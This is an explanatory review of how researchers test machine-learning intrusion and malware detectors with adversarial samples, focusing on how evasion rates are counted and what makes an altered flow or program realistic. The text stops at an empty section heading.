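# Testing machine-learning intrusion detectors with adversarial samples: realism, working malware and the limits of evasion rates

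## Intrusion detectors, adversarial generators and how evasion is counted

An intrusion detector is software that monitors a network or a computer and flags activity that looks malicious. The idea dates from around 1980, when James Anderson proposed tools to help administrators review audit records for signs of misuse. Network detectors analyse traffic, and malware detectors classify programs as harmful or harmless. Many products of both types now use machine learning, so a statistical model trained on past examples of attacks and ordinary activity makes at least part of the decision.

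Malware writers have good reason to look for mistakes in trained models, so researchers try to find those mistakes first. They take malicious inputs that a detector catches, alter them until it labels them benign, and count how many get through. An input altered this way is an adversarial sample, and a program that produces such samples automatically is an adversarial generator. Papers usually report the count as a single percentage, the evasion rate, and a high rate suggests that the detector is weak. But an altered traffic record may describe a connection that no computer could make, and an altered program may crash when opened. The significance of an evasion rate therefore depends on whether the researchers checked for such failures and what number they divided by.

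### From packets and programs to numbers

Older detectors use signatures, which are patterns or rules that describe known attacks. In *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) contrast these with anomaly-based detectors, which model normal behaviour and flag departures from it, and with hybrids of the two. Signatures miss attacks that nobody has catalogued yet. Anomaly detection can catch some of those, but it raises more false alarms whenever ordinary behaviour changes. Many of the detectors in adversarial tests are classifiers trained on labelled examples of both attacks and normal activity.

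A network detector of this type usually works on flows rather than raw packets. Wu (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, defines a flow as a sequence of packets with the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. CICFlowMeter, a widely used tool, groups the packets travelling in both directions and computes statistics on them. *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025) reports more than 80 of these statistics, including duration, packet count, byte count and packet length, with separate values for each direction. Because a stream of traffic has no natural end, Wu also cuts it into fixed-length time windows, which split a long connection into several partial flows.

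Each statistic is a feature, and the feature space is the set of all rows of numbers that the model could receive. The packets belong to the problem space, the world of real objects. The step from packets to features cannot be reversed, because many different packet sequences produce the same row and some rows correspond to no packet sequence.

Detectors reduce programs to features in a similar way. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes static features, which a detector gathers without running the program, from dynamic ones, such as the sequence of requests that a running program makes to the operating system. Static analysis is faster, but it can miss code that a file decrypts only when it runs. The standard static format in research comes from a series of datasets named EMBER. *EMBER2024*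 (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides the latest version, along with data on more than 3.2 million files. It represents a Windows program as 2,568 numbers, which cover header fields, section sizes, the frequency of each byte value, statistics on text strings, details of the digital signature, and any warnings from parsing the file.

### Thresholds and false alarms

The model normally outputs a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless activity. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags.

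The benchmark classifier of Joyce and colleagues detects 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. One mistake in a hundred may sound tolerable, but an organisation that scans a million harmless files would then face 10,000 false alarms, and Joyce and colleagues note that many uses require a rate below 0.1%. Strictness costs detections. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, ran an older EMBER classifier at a threshold meant to keep false positives under 0.1%, and it flagged only 42.1% of the malware in one of their two collections. (They took the threshold from figures for an earlier version of the model, so the true false-positive rate may differ.)

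Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes a detector easier to evade, because an altered sample's score doesn't have to drop as far to fall below it. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) addresses this by reporting results at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, with each model's threshold set on the same benign files.

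### How generators search

Rosenberg and colleagues state the generator's task as an optimisation problem. For an input x that the classifier f labels correctly, the generator must find the smallest change r such that f(x + r) differs from f(x) and x + r stays within the set of permitted inputs. Generators differ mainly in how they search for r.

A gradient-based generator uses the model's own mathematics. The gradient states how quickly the model's error changes as each feature moves a little, and so in which direction to push. Some methods take a single step in that direction. Others take many small steps and, after each one, pull the sample back inside a fixed limit. That limit is the perturbation budget, the largest alteration that the test allows. A common version caps the change to any single feature at a value ε:

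|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

The budget came from research on images, where a small ε keeps the alteration invisible to a person. Nobody looks at a network flow in that way. For many security features, "small" also has no clear meaning. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if a program's request to write a file is changed to some other request, there is no obvious scale for measuring the change. Keeping a sample within the budget limits how far it moves in feature space but does not make it realistic.

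Query-based search works without access to the model's internals. The generator submits a sample, observes the output, revises the sample and tries again. If the output includes a score, the generator can estimate the gradient from the scores of neighbouring inputs. If it gets only a verdict, it has to search along the boundary where the verdict changes. For program files, the search often chooses from ready-made changes to the whole file, guided by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for evasion) or by a genetic algorithm that combines and ranks candidates. The number of queries also indicates how difficult evasion is, since a cloud service may charge for each query or flag a burst of them as suspicious. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) reports the average number of queries alongside the evasion rate.

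The remaining approach trains a generative model to produce the samples. In the best-known design, the generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. As training goes on, the fake data becomes more like the real data, which in an evasion test is benign activity. Liu and colleagues list autoencoders, diffusion models and large language models among the other families that researchers apply to intrusion detection, for tasks that include producing adversarial traffic and extra training data. They also warn that generated data can match real traffic statistically without behaving like it. The categories overlap in practice, and at least one malware generator combines a generative adversarial network with reinforcement learning.

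### Access and transfer

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box tests as those that assume full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much. The main reason for running such tests, as NIST notes, is that they show how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. A black-box test assumes little or no knowledge, often just the ability to submit queries. Grey-box tests fall between the two, but researchers disagree on where the boundaries are. NIST classes a generator that receives the model's confidence score as black-box, while Rosenberg and colleagues class it as grey-box. Two "black-box" results may therefore not be comparable, because one generator may have received a score and the other only a verdict.

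In a transfer test, the tester builds samples against a substitute model, without querying the target, and then submits the finished samples to the target. This works to the extent that models trained for the same task make similar mistakes. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight methods to generate samples against one neural network and tried them on fifteen network detectors, including the substitute. The three strongest methods had median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88, two others averaged about half, and the rest did worse.

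Malware samples can transfer much less well. Košťál and Jureček cite earlier results for one generator that evaded its target classifier 53.84% of the time, a different research classifier 11.41% of the time, and commercial antivirus products 2.31% of the time on average. A version of the same generator that chose its alterations at random evaded the antivirus products 11.65% of the time, so what the trained version had learned was mostly specific to one model.

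Attacks with different levels of access also tend to differ in other ways. Li and colleagues found that a white-box generator evaded an undefended malware detector every time, whereas a black-box generator evaded it 13% of the time. This gap cannot be attributed to access alone, because the white-box generator changed the numbers that the model receives, while the black-box generator had to change program files and keep them working.

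### Why developers run these tests

Adversarial samples can help developers choose between models. In Alatawi's experiment, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, beat LightGBM, another tree-based model, on ordinary test data. Their F1-scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms into one measure, were 0.99 and 0.92. When adversarial samples were mixed in, the share of attacks caught fell from 0.97 to 0.65 for the random forest, but only from 0.98 to 0.87 for LightGBM. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test scores would have picked the more fragile model. The experiment altered feature values rather than packets, so it measures the models' sensitivity but doesn't show whether an attacker could produce the same inputs.

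Tests can also expose features that a model relies on too heavily. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) found that in network intrusion data a generator needed to alter very few features to produce the intended result. A developer who knows which ones can drop them or combine them with others that are harder to manipulate. The samples can also serve as training data, since a detector trained on them may learn to catch them. Košťál and Jureček built their collection partly for that purpose.

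Testing before deployment lets the developer act on the results, but the tests may not be hard enough. NIST observes that the field has a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

### What the percentage divides

Let D be the number of malicious samples that the detector flags before alteration. Let M be the number of those that it misses afterwards, and V the number of missed samples that are also valid, meaning that they could exist and the attack still works. Then:

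Evasion rate = M / D

Valid evasion rate = V / D

In an invented example, a detector flags 950 of a tester's 1,000 malicious samples. A generator alters those 950, and the detector now misses 760. On inspection, 152 of the 760 are valid and working. The evasion rate is 80% (760 of 950), and the valid evasion rate is 16% (152 of 950). Published work also uses several other ratios of such counts.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Result |
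|---|---|---|
| Missed after alteration, out of those detected before | 760 / 950 | 80% |
| Missed, valid and working, out of those detected before | 152 / 950 | 16% |
| Missed after alteration, out of all malicious samples | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |
| Missed at the end, including the 50 missed from the start | 810 / 1,000 | 81% |
| Valid and working, out of those missed after alteration | 152 / 760 | 20% |

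Suppose that only 160 of the 950 altered samples were valid, and the detector missed 152 of them. A tester who discards the invalid samples first gets an evasion rate of 152 / 160, or 95%. That rate measures how likely a valid altered sample is to get past the detector, but it greatly overstates how often the generator succeeds, because 790 of its 950 attempts produced nothing usable. *NetGuise* (2026), which concerns the classifiers that censors use to identify traffic, avoids this problem by counting invalid flows as failures and reporting the share of valid flows separately.

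The invented gap between 80% and 16% is plausible. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) found that up to 80.3% of the samples from common generators were invalid, and that the measured severity of most attacks fell by more than half once they filtered out the invalid samples.

An evasion rate depends heavily on which files are counted, even before anyone checks validity. In Košťál and Jureček's first collection, the EMBER classifier originally detected 18,750 files, and 18,441 of these (98.4%) had an altered version that evaded it. Of the 44,347 files in the finished set, 41,037 (92.5%) go undetected, but this set also includes altered versions of malware that the classifier had already missed. The two rates are not comparable, because 57.9% of the source files were undetected before any generator altered them. No single generator achieved the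 98.4%, since Košťál and Jureček ran six generator configurations and kept the best result for each file. They also did not test whether the altered programs still ran, so the valid evasion rate is unknown.

When the denominator of an evasion rate includes attacks that a detector already missed, very different detectors can look alike. Alatawi divides by all adversarial samples. The test set combined 230,879 unaltered attacks with 205,224 altered ones. Calculating roughly from those sizes and the published recall figures, the random forest missed about 71% of the altered attacks, and linear discriminant analysis, a much simpler classifier, missed about 72%. Before alteration, the random forest had missed 3% of attacks and the simpler model had missed 57%. If the attacks missed at first stayed missed, alteration allowed about 70% of the attacks that the random forest had been catching to evade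 it, but only about a third of those that the simpler model had been catching. The paper gives the average success rate against undefended models as 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the results. By the same arithmetic, the recall figures fit 0.56.

Counting evasion only over previously detected samples makes it harder to compare models, because each model detects a different set. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only the malware that all nine of their models detected. This gave every model the same test files, but limited them to files that even the weakest model detected. In one month, at the strictest threshold, there were only 54 such files, so a single file changes the evasion rate by almost two percentage points.

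### A model is not a security system

Most published evasion rates describe a single model, but an organisation usually relies on several layers of defence. Joyce and colleagues note that antivirus products combine signatures and hand-written heuristics with machine learning. A sample that evades the model may still match a signature, or another tool may detect its malicious behaviour. In the invented example, if a further layer stops 114 of the 152 working samples, 38 get through, or 4% of the original 950.

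Measuring how often samples evade every layer of a defence requires testing the layers together. The layers may fail on the same samples or on different ones, so multiplying their separate evasion rates does not give the combined rate. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tests a malware classifier together with a drift detector that picks out the most unusual files for a human analyst. The paper reports the success rate against the classifier alone and an overall rate that counts only samples that evade the classifier and stay off the analyst's list. The more files the analyst can inspect, the harder the combined system is to evade.

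Tests on commercial products come closer to measuring a whole system. Košťál and Jureček submitted their samples to VirusTotal, a service that at the time ran each file through 70 antivirus engines, and most of the leading products resisted them well. They caution that the engines on VirusTotal may run with different settings from the versions customers install, for instance without the cloud service that runs a suspicious file and monitors its behavior.

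## The formal conditions for a realistic adversarial sample

The valid evasion rate counts a missed sample only if the altered traffic or program could exist and the attack still works. To apply that rule, a tester needs to define both requirements in a way that fits packets as well as programs. A widely used definition comes from a framework that Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues released in 2019 and published in 2020. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues published the extended version in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2025). Newer generators still use the framework's conditions. For example, *REPLICANT* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to Android malware, uses them as its criteria for a genuine attack.

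### Objects, features and the missing way back

The framework starts from a feature mapping φ, which turns a real object z, such as a connection or a program, into the row of numbers x = φ(z) that the model receives. A generator that alters x directly still has to find a real object whose features are the altered numbers.

Turning altered features back into a real sample is rarely a problem with images, because an image's features are more or less its pixels and almost any combination of pixel values is still an image. Traffic and programs are harder because, as Quiring (2021) notes, their problem space and feature space do not match one to one. For example, ten packets of 500 bytes have the same packet count and byte count as five packets of 900 bytes and five of 100. If a generator outputs "10 packets, 5,000 bytes", someone has to choose among the many connections that fit, and perhaps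 only a few carry out the attack.

The mapping also has no usable gradient, because real objects change in steps. A sender cannot add a third of a packet, and changing one byte in a program's header can stop the program from loading. So a generator may compute which way to change the feature values without identifying which edit to the object would do it.

Edits also change features that nobody meant to change. Suppose a generator wants to shift a program's features by δ and adds some borrowed code to do it. The borrowed code needs parameters, declarations and other supporting material, and these count as features too. The altered program z′ then has the features

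φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side-effect features. They follow no gradient, so they can raise the detector's score or lower it. If the generator had already pushed the sample as far towards "benign" as the known rules allow, side effects can only leave it there or pull it back. If the sample had barely crossed the threshold, it may end up on either side. The same addition can also have different side effects in two different programs. A tester therefore has to compute the features again from the finished object and run the detector on those.

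### Four conditions on the altered object

Let T be a sequence of edits, so that T(z) is the altered object. In this framework, T(z) is realistic if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | In notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | T ∈ 𝒯 | The attacker could really make these edits |
| Preserved semantics | ⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦T(z)⟧^τ for every test τ in Υ | The original and the altered object give the same result on every test in a chosen suite |
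| Plausibility | π(T(z)) = 1 for every check π in Π | The object looks realistic to a person who inspects it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every operation A in Λ | Ordinary clean-up before the model runs leaves the alteration in place |

The available transformations depend on who the attacker is and what they have access to. In the Android experiment that accompanied the framework, the generator could add code to an app but not remove any, because removal might break the malware. Plausibility is the vaguest of the conditions. It can mean that an app's code resembles that of a real, working app. It is less clear what plausibility adds to the other conditions for network flows, which people seldom inspect one at a time.

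A realistic adversarial sample must be robust to preprocessing. A defender may clean up a program before passing it to the model, for instance by removing code that can never run. If the evasion depended on that code, the sample fails, even though it would have fooled the model without this step. Pierazzi and colleagues compared ten earlier attacks on classifiers of images, audio, text and software. The papers on three of them did not address preprocessing, and three more attacks would not have survived the forms of preprocessing discussed in their papers. An evasion rate measured without preprocessing may therefore be higher than the rate for the same model with its usual preprocessing.

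### Three versions of the same test

Rosenberg and colleagues require the generator to keep the altered input within the set of permitted inputs. What counts as permitted varies widely between tests. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) separate three objectives in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. In their notation, H(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, t is the generator's target label (here "benign"), and D is a measure of distance.

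In unconstrained feature space, any row of numbers is permitted, and the generator looks for the nearest one that gets the wanted label:

minimise D(x, x′) such that H(x′) = t

In constrained feature space, the tester first writes down a list Ω of domain constraints, which are rules that every real input obeys. The rows that obey all of them form the feasible set X_Ω, and the generator must stay inside it:

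minimise D(x, x′) such that H(x′) = t and x′ ∈ X_Ω

In the problem space, the generator edits the object itself, and the tester computes the features afterwards. Γ stands for the framework's four conditions together, and |T| is the number of edits:

minimise |T| such that H(φ(T(z))) = t and T(z) satisfies Γ

(The original framework looks for the edits that push the score furthest towards the wanted label, rather than for the fewest edits, but the conditions are the same.)

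Realistic adversarial samples take longer to generate. In the malware tests of Dyrmishi and colleagues, an unconstrained generator took 0.002 seconds per sample, a constrained one 36 seconds, and one that edited real program files 45.3 seconds. The gap was much smaller for botnet traffic, where the unconstrained generator took 0.12 seconds and the constrained one 0.95. These timings don't include the work of the expert who has to write the constraints, or setting up the isolated machine needed to edit live malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues see these demands as the main reason why most research has stayed in unconstrained feature space.

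Searching for evading feature rows still provides some information about whether a real evading object exists. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an evading object can exist only if the feasible set contains an evading row. A complete search of the feasible set that found no such row would therefore rule out evading objects, but a generator that stops early has not made a complete search. Finding an evading row does not prove that an evading object exists, because there may be no permitted edit that produces that row. It would be proof if real edits could change every feature by any permitted amount, which is close to true of pixels but far from true of programs. Rullo (2026) notes in *Phantomware* that generating working malware variants may not produce any that evade the detector. Some edits that keep a program intact do not change anything the detector considers.

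### The rules that real traffic obeys

Constrained tests depend on the list Ω, which can include very different kinds of rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention features the attacker cannot alter, data types, and relations between features. In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues add network protocol rules and limits on what a sender controls. In *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino (2023) adds rules that hold only for a particular class of attack.

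| Type of constraint | Example from network flows |
|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The protocol must stay the same if the attack works over only one protocol |
| Data type | A packet count is a whole number, and a yes-or-no feature is 0 or 1 |
| Protocol rule | A flow that uses UDP, a protocol without connections, has no TCP flags |
| Arithmetic identity | Bytes per second equals bytes divided by duration |
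| Limit on the sender's control | Round-trip time depends on the network and on the other machine |
| Rule specific to an attack class | An attack meant to overload a server must send requests fast enough to do so |

Protocol specifications and feature definitions supply some of these rules, and testers often infer the rest from data. Sheatsley and colleagues identify features, chiefly the transport protocol, whose value limits the values other features can take. They then record which features and values occur together in the training data, and the generator has to respect those pairings. A pairing missing from the data may still be possible, and Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that their method can learn rules that the real protocols do not impose. Even under these rules, their generators caused misclassification more than 95% of the time, so the constraints alone did not protect the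 models. However, the generators only altered feature values and sent no traffic.

Vitorino divides the rules by what they protect. A sample is valid if it obeys the rules of the domain, so that a network could carry it, and coherent if it also keeps the characteristics that make its attack class work. Vitorino's example is an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open. It sends a packet after gaps of 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30. Suppose that a generator alters the shortest and longest gaps in the flow record:

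| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | The attack still works |
| 18 s | 32 s | A network could carry this flow, but the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives |
| 26 s | 24 s | No such flow can exist, because the shortest gap is longer than the longest |

A detector might label all three rows benign, but only the row with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds is a working attack. Vitorino adds that if a generator slows down an attack that relies on speed until it no longer overloads the server, it becomes ordinary traffic. The detector is then right to label it benign, so it would be wrong to count the sample as a miss.

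Vitorino uses "valid" more narrowly than the term "valid evasion rate" does, since that rate requires a sample to be both valid and coherent. Validity is also much easier to check automatically than coherence. To approximate coherence, Vitorino's generator keeps each numerical feature within the range recorded for the sample's attack class. A range taken from one set of recordings can exclude workable variants that nobody recorded, and it can also admit combinations of in-range values that fail. In the web-server example, whether the attack works depends on the server's time limit, which does not appear in the flow record.

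### A worked example

A flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes that lasts 2 seconds has a rate of 5,000 / 2 = 2,500 bytes per second and a mean packet size of 5,000 / 10 = 500 bytes. Suppose the detector treats a high rate as suspicious, and a generator is used to halve the flow's rate.

| Version | Packets | Bytes | Duration | Bytes per second | Mean packet size | Do the identities hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
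| Original | 10 | 5,000 | 2 s | 2,500 | 500 | Yes |
| Only the rate changed | 10 | 5,000 | 2 s | 1,250 | 500 | No |
| Same data, sent more slowly | 10 | 5,000 | 4 s | 1,250 | 500 | Yes |
| Half the data, same duration | 10 | 2,500 | 2 s | 1,250 | 250 | Yes |
| Tiny packets | 10 | 100 | 2 s | 50 | 10 | Yes |

If the generator changes only the rate, the row describes a connection that carried 5,000 bytes in 2 seconds at 1,250 bytes per second. At that rate, a connection carries only 2,500 bytes in 2 seconds, so no sender could produce this flow.

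A real sender can halve the data rate, but only by changing other features too. Sending the same data over 4 seconds also cuts the packet rate from 5 per second to 2.5 and raises the average gap between packets from 0.22 to 0.44 seconds. If the detector has learned to associate long gaps with attacks, these side-effect features could give the slower flow a higher score than the original. Sending half the data keeps the timing the same but changes the packet size, and the attack may have needed the missing 2,500 bytes.

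Changing any one of the five numbers on its own, not only the rate, breaks at least one identity, because packets, bytes and duration determine the other two. A generator that changes all five independently will almost never produce a combination that satisfies both identities. Flow records with more than 80 features contain many more such dependencies, which helps to explain the large shares of invalid samples that Grini and colleagues measured.

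The obvious fix is to generate only the packet count, byte count and duration, and to calculate the rate and mean size from them. Every row would then satisfy the identities.

### Why obeying the known rules is not enough

The row of tiny packets satisfies both identities but is still impossible if the flow uses TCP and the byte count includes headers. A TCP packet sent over IPv4 carries at least 40 bytes of headers, so 10 packets need at least 400 bytes, not 100. A tester who listed only the arithmetic rules would accept this row.

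Adding the rule about headers fixes that case but not others. The five numbers don't record how many bytes each side sent. Suppose the server sent 4,000 of the original 5,000 bytes. An attacker who trims their own packets can remove at most 1,000 bytes, so they can't bring the total down to 2,500 unless the server also sends less.

In *What is the Problem Space?*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) note that an attacker issues commands on a computer they control. The computer produces packets, a router captures them, other software turns them into flow records, and the detector reads the records. The attacker normally has no access to anything after the first step. Yet in a review of 316 papers, Verkerken and colleagues found that earlier work altered packets or flow records that had already been collected. A flow altered in this way may obey every rule of the network and still be one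 that the attacker could not produce. For example, someone who can only run a program on the host may be unable to add an exact number of bytes to one chosen packet, especially if the traffic is encrypted.

They propose defining an alteration as a different set of operations, on the same computers, that reaches the same goal. They concede that an attacker who has taken over a router could do more. They base their view of what most attackers can do on reasoning about a typical network rather than on observed attacks, but this view makes testers responsible for stating which machines the imagined attacker controls.

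If the list of rules is too loose, the feasible set contains impossible rows and the detector looks weaker than it is, while a list that is too strict excludes real evasions and makes the detector look safer than it is. Rules inferred from a limited recording can make both errors at once. The proof that an evading object requires an evading row in the feasible set also assumes that the list excludes nothing real. Every realistic sample satisfies all the rules if they are correct, but a sample that satisfies all the known rules may still be unrealistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise say that every feasible row could occur in reality only if Ω captures the domain's constraints exactly. A tester has to produce the packets or the program to show that a sample can exist.

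### Small changes and realistic changes

The worked example shows how little a perturbation budget has to do with realism. Lowering only the rate, from 2,500 to 2,499, changes one feature by 0.04% and makes the row impossible. Doubling the packets, bytes and duration changes three features by 100%, but the result is an ordinary flow that lasted longer.

Sheatsley and colleagues prefer to count the features the generator changes, because an attacker may control only a few. The count is a reasonable measure of how much access an attacker needs. But it measures realism no better than the other distances do, because changing a single feature, such as the rate, can make a sample unrealistic.

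Distance in feature space is also a poor guide to the attacker's effort. Verkerken and colleagues made a minimal change to the command that launched a password-guessing attack. The detector had caught every flow from the original command but caught none from the altered one, because the small change at the host moved the features a long way. The framework's Android experiment included a classifier hardened so that a generator would have to alter more features to evade it. The generator did alter more, but every app it managed to modify evaded the hardened classifier, and by general measures such as size these apps were much like those that evaded the ordinary classifier. The number of altered features therefore overstated the hardened classifier's robustness.

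### Preserved semantics depends on the tests

Under the framework's formula, whether a sample preserves semantics depends on the test suite Υ, which the tester chooses. If the suite only tests whether the program starts, a program that starts and then does nothing passes. If the suite is empty, every program passes. In the earlier invented example, a stricter suite that rejected half of the 152 working samples would lower the valid evasion rate from 16% to 8%, even though the detector and the samples were the same.

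One way to avoid relying on tests is to use only edits that preserve behaviour by design. The Android experiment did this by adding code that would never run. Each altered app was then installed and started on a simulated phone, a basic check that could not cover everything the app might do. Edits labelled "semantic-preserving" still need checking. Hort (2025), in *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators*, examined 39 published edits to source code that were supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged and found that 23 of them changed it. The edits came from research on software defects, so the proportion may not be the same for malware.

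*AsmRAG* (2026) uses a stricter definition that doesn't involve a test suite. An altered program is valid only if its observable execution traces, such as its memory writes and requests to the operating system, are equivalent to those of the original. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike on every input, so in practice a tester still compares a limited number of runs. Requiring identical traces can also rule out working attacks, because one extra, harmless request changes the trace without affecting the attack.

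Unaltered programs also behave differently from one run to the next. *Tarallo* (2025) ran original and altered malware five times each in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records behaviour, and judged that the malware's function had survived in 89% of cases. An earlier study had reported 100%, but *Tarallo* notes that previous work did not repeat the runs. Some of the differences in the other 11% of cases may be random variation rather than damage, so neither percentage establishes how many programs still worked. Comparing several runs of the unaltered program would show how much variation to expect.

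For network attacks, the tester also has to decide what the attack was meant to achieve. Verkerken and colleagues point out that a goal can be broad, such as scanning a network for open ports, or narrow, such as doing so slowly with one particular tool. The broader the goal, the more changes count as preserving it. A scan that takes a week instead of a minute still finds the open ports, but it is useless to an attacker who has access for only an hour.

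## Experiments on recorded network flows

The easiest way to test a network detector is to take a public dataset of recorded flows, change the numbers in the attack rows, and run the detector again. Anyone can repeat the experiment without a laboratory network, and a generator can alter thousands of rows in minutes. But no altered traffic crosses a network, so at best these tests show how a model responds to rows that follow the tester's rules, which were very few in early experiments.

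Many of these experiments used NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a dataset from 1999. It describes each connection with 41 features in four groups: basic facts such as protocol and duration, the content of the connection (failed logins, for example), statistics on connections in the previous two seconds, and statistics on the previous 100 connections. Its four classes of attack are probes, which scan for weaknesses; denial of service, which overloads a machine; attacks that gain access from outside; and attacks that turn an ordinary account into an administrator's.

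### IDSGAN and its frozen features

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) describes an early generator for this dataset, a generative adversarial network with a third component that stands in for the detector under attack. The generator network takes an attack record and nine random numbers and outputs an altered record. The stand-in detector labels the altered records and a set of normal ones, and returns only those labels. The discriminator network learns to reproduce them. The generator cannot get gradients from the stand-in, so it uses the discriminator's gradients to find changes that look normal. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven types of stand-in, including logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest.

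To keep the attacks working, they froze the features they considered functional for each class. These were the basic facts and the two-second statistics for denial of service, and the basic facts and the content features for the two intrusion classes, which they combined. In a further run, they froze additional features, chosen at random from those the generator had been free to change.

| Attack records | Frozen features | Detected before | Detected after |
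|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Functional only | 73.3% to 84.9% | 0% to 1.6% |
| Denial of service | Functional plus 12 others | 73.3% to 84.9% | 0.6% to 71.0% |
| Intrusion | Functional only | 0.6% to 12.7% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Intrusion | Functional plus 9 others | 0.6% to 12.7% | 0% to 5.0% |

(Each range covers the seven stand-in detectors.)

The intrusion results mean little because the detectors caught hardly any of those attacks even before alteration. Logistic regression detected 0.64% of them before alteration and none afterwards. Lin and colleagues report this as an "evasion increase rate" of 100%, which they calculate as one minus the ratio of the detection rate after alteration to the rate before. This figure equals the evasion rate if no alteration turns a missed attack into a detected one, but here it describes only the 64 attacks in every 10,000 that were detected before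 alteration.

Detection of denial-of-service attacks collapsed, but the size of the drop depended on which features were frozen. With 12 more features frozen, a nearest-neighbour detector still caught 71.0% of the altered attacks, compared with 77.2% of the originals. The list of frozen features therefore needs to be right, but Lin and colleagues took it from an earlier analysis of what the features mean, without running any attacks. Some of the features they left free are also hard for an attacker to set. The statistics on the previous 100 connections depend partly on other people's traffic, and the design allows the generator to add a successful login to a connection that never opened. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use raw traffic and describe the work as an academic discussion on a benchmark.

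### Counting the impossible rows

Other researchers began to check whether the altered rows could exist. In *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* (2020), Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues ran seven generator configurations against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. With most configurations, the network's detection rate fell from 75% of the attacks to about a quarter. The researchers then checked whether each yes-or-no feature in the altered rows was 0 or 1, whether each connection used only one service, and whether every value fell within the range found in the test data.

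Three of the generators adjust nearly every feature, and every row they produced failed all three checks. One row had a login status of −0.1 and belonged to two services. A generator that changed only about two features per row did better, but 67% of its rows still had a fractional value in a yes-or-no feature, and about as many had more than one service. These failures arose partly because the researchers did not clip values to their permitted range, which is a common option. However, the checks did not cover relations between features, so even a row that passed all three might be impossible.

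The problem also appears outside NSL-KDD. Alatwi and Morisset (2023), in *Realism versus Performance for Adversarial Examples Against DL-based NIDS*, compared ten generators on two datasets, one from wireless sensor networks and one on botnets of connected devices. They built a measure of "attack unrealism" from the size and pattern of the alterations, and concluded that some generators that evaded detection well were not realistic.

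Grini and colleagues applied seven generators to the attack records in NSL-KDD, with a neural network as the target, then removed the invalid rows and measured evasion again. The highest invalid rate for any generator was 80.3%, and methods that change every feature at once tended to do worst. After filtering, what they call the severity of the attacks fell by between 52.49% and 99.84% for most generators.

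### What the filter kept and rejected

These figures depend on the filter's accuracy. The published version keeps a row only if the protocol is TCP, the service and connection flag are ones that TCP allows, and the yes-or-no features are 0 or 1. It takes lists of services and flags for UDP and ICMP as inputs, but has no step that accepts a row with either protocol. NSL-KDD contains attacks over both, including ICMP floods. If the researchers ran this version on all the attack records, it rejected those attacks even when the altered records were still valid, and the reported share of invalid samples is too high. The paper labels the procedure as the TCP case, so there may have been matching versions for the other protocols, but it does not describe any.

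The filter's treatment of yes-or-no features is also in doubt. According to the text, the filter rounds them to the nearest whole number, so 0.9 becomes 1. But the published procedure converts them to integers, which in many programming languages drops the fraction, so 0.9 becomes 0. If the fraction is dropped, a generator that slightly lowered every feature would appear to have removed the TCP label from a TCP flow, and the filter would reject the row.

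In other respects the filter is too lenient. It does not check any arithmetic relation among durations, packet counts and byte counts, so it would accept the impossible flow from the earlier example, in which only the rate changed. Errors in the two directions could partly cancel out, but nobody can tell from the published numbers whether they do.

Grini and colleagues also tested whether samples made against their neural network would transfer to other models. A few of the results show how much the effect of filtering varied:

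| Target model | Generator | Severity before filtering | Severity after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Many small gradient steps | 54.38% | 0.16% |
| Support vector machine | Many small gradient steps | 53.80% | 1.70% |
| Random forest | Carlini–Wagner, which trades the size of the change against confidence | 39.20% | 31.39% |
| Nearest neighbour | Saliency method, which changes a few influential features | 35.39% | 44.13% |

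The researchers give no formula for severity, but they probably divided by the surviving rows only, because severity rose for the nearest-neighbour model. If they had divided by all the altered rows both times, discarding some of them could not have raised the result, unless the rounding itself caused new misses. Dividing by the surviving rows only would make the filtered severity higher than the valid evasion rate.

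### Putting the rules inside the search

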